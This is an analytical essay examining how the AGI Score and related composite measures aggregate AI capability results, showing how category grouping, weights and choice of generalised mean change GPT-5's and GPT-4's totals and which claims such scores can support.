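On the task reading, the categories only sort problems, so the total can be at most a formative index. A reflective total requires a common cause of the ten results, and sorting problems involves no claim about causes. Researchers could look for such a cause separately. For instance, larger models do better on most tests, so a weighted sum of test scores might serve as a rough gauge of model size. But the AGI Score would be an odd gauge of that kind, because its equal weights were chosen to favour breadth, not to track a cause, and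 it includes a category in which both tested models scored zero.

Hendrycks and colleagues borrow a comparison between overall intelligence and an engine's horsepower. The comparison also fits an index better than a common cause, because horsepower results from the parts working together and doesn't make the pistons good. However, an engineer can measure horsepower directly on a test bench, without grading each part and averaging the grades, while the AGI Score has no equivalent direct measurement.

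Human intelligence scores may be formative too. Van der Maas and colleagues defend this possibility with mutualism, a theory in which abilities help each other develop. A child with a good memory picks up words faster, and a larger vocabulary makes new material easier to remember. After some years, children who are good at one tend to be good at the other, although no general ability caused both. If mutualism is right, a search for the gene or brain area behind general intelligence will fail, just as a search for the gene for health would. *Intelligence Can Be Used to Make a More Equitable Society* says that process overlap theory, which explains intelligence by the interaction of many general and specific processes, also leads to a formative view.

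These are theories about people, and psychologists still dispute them, but they mean that supporters of the AGI Score can't simply assume that adding up human abilities measures a single thing, even in humans. The argument doesn't count against the individual categories. Van der Maas and colleagues think that working memory may well depend on identifiable brain processes even if general intelligence doesn't. Similarly, a zero for memory storage could be good evidence of a missing memory system even if the total of 57% measured nothing beyond the ten results.

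### The domain behind the number

An index can still have a definite meaning if its makers specify which tasks it covers. Michael Kane, a specialist in the validity of educational tests, distinguished two sets of tasks, which *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on* applies to school exams. The "universe of generalisation" contains every task that the exam might reasonably have included, given its syllabus. The "target domain" is larger and contains any task that involves the trait being tested. A pupil's score on a geography exam may show how they would do on other exams for the same syllabus, but not how well they could plan a route across an unfamiliar city.

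For the AGI Score, the universe would be all the tasks that fit its specifications. The target domain would be everything that calls for the cognitive versatility of a well-educated adult. To make claims about the universe, an evaluator has to sample it properly. Claims about the target domain also require some reason to think that the specifications cover it. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their coverage is limited, since their knowledge tests are selective and their examples are in English and not culturally neutral.

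A total score has its most straightforward meaning under the definition of generality that Dhar and colleagues propose, which is average performance over a distribution of tasks. If an evaluator picks one of the ten categories at random and then a task at random from it, a system with an average success rate of 57% across the categories has a 57% chance of solving the task. This interpretation doesn't require the category scores to have a common cause. It also makes the weights easy to understand, because each is the chance of drawing that category.

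GPT-5's AGI Score of 57% doesn't show what share of tasks it can solve, even within the score's own specifications, because the score often gives points for passing a threshold. For example, a system that just misses one of the two pass marks for common sense earns nothing, while one that just clears both earns the full 2%. Reporting success rates on random samples from defined pools of tasks would fix this.

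An average success rate also conceals which tasks the system fails. Dhar and colleagues point out that two models can have the same average even though one fails only the hardest tasks and the other fails trivial ones. They therefore add a measure of spread:

S² = ∫ (*h* − *h̄*)² ψ(*h*) d*h*

Here *h* is difficulty, ψ(*h*) is the model's success rate at that difficulty, and *h̄* is the average difficulty of the tasks it solves. Suppose tasks are spread evenly over difficulties from 0 to 10. One model solves all the tasks up to difficulty 5 and none above it, so S is about 3.2. Another solves half the tasks at every difficulty, so S is about 6.5. Both solve 50% of the tasks overall, but a user can tell from a task's difficulty whether the first model will solve it.

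Dhar and colleagues call 1/S a direct measure of generality, so their paper uses the word in two senses. The measure can't replace the average, because a model that solves only tasks below difficulty 1 has an S of about 0.3 and therefore rates as far more general than either of the other two models. It also requires a single difficulty scale for every kind of task, and nobody has one that can place both a hard question about rhythm and a hard question about calculus.

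### The same results in fewer categories

Even with equal weights, a total score depends on where the categories begin and end. As a percentage of the marks available in each category, GPT-5 scored 90 for knowledge, 100 for reading and writing, 100 for mathematics, 70 for on-the-spot reasoning, 40 for working memory, 0 for memory storage, 40 for memory retrieval, 40 for vision, 60 for hearing and 30 for speed. The mean of these ten scores is 57.

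If the designers had made long-term memory a single category, GPT-5 would have scored 20 in it, the average of 0 and 40, and its total would have been 550/9, or 61. If they had instead kept the memory categories separate but combined knowledge, literacy and mathematics into one category of school learning, GPT-5 would have scored 96.7 in that category, and its total would have been 376.7/8, or 47. The regroupings in the table are illustrations, and Hendrycks and colleagues did not propose them.

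| Grouping | Categories | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 10 | 27% | 57% |
| Storage and retrieval merged | 9 | 28% | 61% |
| All three memory categories merged | 8 | 29% | 65% |
| Knowledge, literacy and mathematics merged | 8 | 19% | 47% |

GPT-5's answers are the same in every row, but its total changes because merging categories reduces their combined weight. The two long-term memory categories count for 20% of the published score but 11% when merged into one category out of nine. These groupings have some precedent. DeepMind's taxonomy has a single faculty for memory, and Cattell and Horn at first distinguished only two broad abilities, one of which covered what a person has learned.

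Some conclusions hold however the categories are grouped. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten categories, so no set of positive weights can put GPT-4 ahead. Comparisons between systems with different strengths can depend on the grouping. A hypothetical system that scored 52% in every category would total 52% under any grouping. It would rank below GPT-5 in the published version but above it if knowledge, literacy and mathematics were merged into one category.

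Changing the weights directly has a similar effect. If each category had to count for at least 5% and at most 15%, GPT-5's total could range from 43.5% to 70.5%. Designers also choose weights inside each category. Of the ten points for hearing, four are for recognising speech, three are for the model's own voice, and rhythm, musical judgement and telling apart the sounds within words get one each. GPT-5 earned all four points for recognising speech, two for its voice and none for the rest. If the five parts had equal weights, its hearing score would fall from 60% to 33% and its total from 57% to 54%.

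Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that their weights are one of many possible choices and that others could be reasonable. Van der Maas and colleagues go further and hold that no such index has a universally best formula. They would choose the formula that best predicts something people care about, such as success in education or at work. The number of books a person owns could then be part of an intelligence index if it improved the prediction.

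By this standard, the right weights for an AI index depend on what it should predict. Memory storage deserves a large weight in predicting how well a system will manage a months-long project, and a small one in predicting how well it will translate a single letter. To estimate ten weights from data, researchers would need results in every category for many more than ten systems, along with a record of how well each did in practice. Hendrycks and colleagues graded only two models, so they could not have estimated weights this way, and they did not design the score to predict economic effects.

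### Making a zero count for more

In a plain average, each extra point is worth the same wherever a system earns it, so excellent mathematics can make up for having no memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a general system needs adequate ability in every essential category. He proposes replacing the plain average with a family of averages called generalised means:

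M*ₚ* = [(s₁^*p* + s₂^*p* + … + s*ₙ*^*p*) / *n*]^(1/*p*)

The *s* values are the category results, *n* is the number of categories, and the exponent *p* sets how far a strength can make up for a weakness. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the plain average. The formula is undefined when *p* is 0, so the total is taken to be the value it approaches there, the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the results. As *p* falls further, the lowest result has more influence on the total.

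The table shows how this affects a system scored on only two categories, with 90 in one and 10 in the other. It also gives Fourati's published results for the two GPT models. His plain average for GPT-5 is 58, the higher of its two published totals.

| Exponent *p* | Scores of 90 and 10 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain average) | 50 | 27 | 58 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 16 | 50 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 30 | 0 | 16 |
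| −0.5 | 22.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A system that scored 50 in both categories would get 50 in every row. Fourati also averages the results over all exponents from −1 to 1, to avoid relying on any one of them. The average is 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

GPT-5 has a zero among its category scores, so its geometric mean should be 0. Fourati gets 16 by replacing any zero with one millionth of full marks. Replacing zeros with one trillionth instead would reduce the result to 4, and no fact about GPT-5 could show which replacement is right.

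The strict averages also rise sharply when a score of zero improves slightly. If GPT-5 had scored 1% instead of 0% on memory storage, its plain average would have risen by only a tenth of a point, but its geometric mean would have risen from 16 to 39 and Fourati's combined figure from 24 to about 36. Yet an assistant that remembers 1% of what it should is hardly more useful than one that remembers nothing.

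Regrouping changes the geometric mean even more than the plain average. Merging storage with retrieval replaces the zero with a 20 and raises GPT-5's geometric mean from 16 to 55. Dividing the categories more finely has the opposite effect. When Fourati applied a weighted geometric mean within on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5's score there fell from 70 to 19 because it had failed to work out card-sorting rules from feedback, a skill worth one of the category's ten points. With a fine enough list, any system or person would score zero on at least one skill.

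Choosing an exponent means assuming how far a gain in one category can compensate for a loss in another. With *p* at 1, a system that scores 90 and 10 keeps the same total if it loses ten points in its better category and gains ten in the other. With *p* at 0, it keeps the same total if the 90 is halved and the 10 is doubled, since 45 × 20 equals 90 × 10. The category results can't show whether either trade leaves the system equally capable, because that depends on what it can do afterwards.

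Fourati argues for stricter averaging partly on the grounds that people who do well in one ability tend to do well in others. This finding shows that very uneven profiles are uncommon in people, but it doesn't show that a system with such a profile can't use one ability in place of another. He also observes that GPT-5's combined score of 24% is closer than its plain average to its ARC-AGI-2 results, which were about 18% and 10% for two versions, and that GPT-4's combined score of 7% is close to its 6% on a set of hard reasoning problems. These comparisons are weak support because a percentage on a test depends on how hard the questions are, and the plain average would have been closer to the results on an easier test.

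His argument that the weakest ability limits the whole system is better. But some missing abilities matter more than others. A deaf person who scored zero for hearing and full marks for everything else would have a plain average of 90, a geometric mean of 25 by Fourati's method, and a harmonic mean of practically 0. Nobody would conclude that this person lacked general intelligence. Someone who could form no new memories would need far more help in daily life but would get the same three averages, because a generalised mean with equal weights treats a zero in any category alike.

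### Ten results without a total

DeepMind's protocol avoids these choices by keeping the ten results separate and comparing each with those of a sample of adults. A reader can see, for example, that a system is weak in memory and decide how much that matters for a particular purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues do publish a total, the AGI Score, but they warn that it could mislead by hiding a critical failure and advise reporting a system's profile as well.

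A profile still requires some decisions about weights, because DeepMind's evaluators would have to combine many tasks into one result for each faculty. Burnell and colleagues mention simply aggregating the task results or fitting a statistical model, and ask evaluators to report how uncertain each result is. If a faculty combined an easy skill with one the system lacked, the profile could hide the gap, as a total can.

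People will also want to turn a profile into a single pass-or-fail result. Burnell and colleagues consider one such test, which a system passes if it scores above the human median in all ten faculties. High scores cannot compensate for low ones, since a single result below the median is enough to fail. If people's results in the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would pass. If every pair of faculties correlated at .5 and the scores followed a normal distribution, one in 11 would. A system could therefore fail this test and still have a better profile than most people.

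### Which claims the results support

Points in the total score can take different amounts of work to earn, so GPT-5's 57% doesn't mean that AI is a little over halfway to AGI. Ten of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 came from vision and hearing. The points it still lacks could take much more work than those already earned, or less.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* examines the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. A definition based on task performance could support this claim, but definitions based on CHC theory or on how efficiently a system learns new skills did not. An economic definition left the matter open without evidence that AI was replacing labour. One researcher made all these judgements, so others might assign some of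 them differently. The definitions measure different things, so a single percentage can't show how close a system is to meeting all of them. In the AGI Score, 100% represents mastery of every tested area, which Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish from merely having a college degree.

Claims about jobs need different evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues define "Replacement AI" separately from AGI, as a system that does almost all tasks better and more affordably than people. The AGI Score does not include the cost of running a system or the specialised know-how that many jobs require. A system with a low total could take over a job that needs only two or three of the categories, and even a high-scoring system could be useless in a job that needs an ability it lacks. Burnell and colleagues also think cognitive tests cannot replace trying a system on the actual work, and they would use such trials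 to predict economic effects.

In the table, "with further evidence" means the category results could form part of a good case for the claim. "Unsupported" means even perfect results in the categories would not answer the main question.

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The system solves these tasks | Supported | Evaluators can check its answers without knowing how it works. |
| It has a gap here | Supported | Failure across a varied set of tasks shows a lack of breadth, whatever the cause. A low partial result has to be broken down by task to locate the gap. |
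| It will solve new tasks of this kind | With further evidence | Evaluators need a large random sample of the category's tasks, or evidence that success on some predicts success on the rest. |
| It has the human ability | With further evidence | Researchers would have to show that the tests measure the same thing in machines as in people. |
| It lacks a component | With further evidence | A failure can have several causes. Knowledge of the design, or an experiment on the system's internal parts, can narrow them down. |
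| It is 57% of the way to AGI | Unsupported | The figure depends on the grouping, the weights and the type of average, and its points are not equal steps towards an agreed end. |
| It can replace workers | Unsupported | This depends on cost, specialised know-how and performance in the job itself. |
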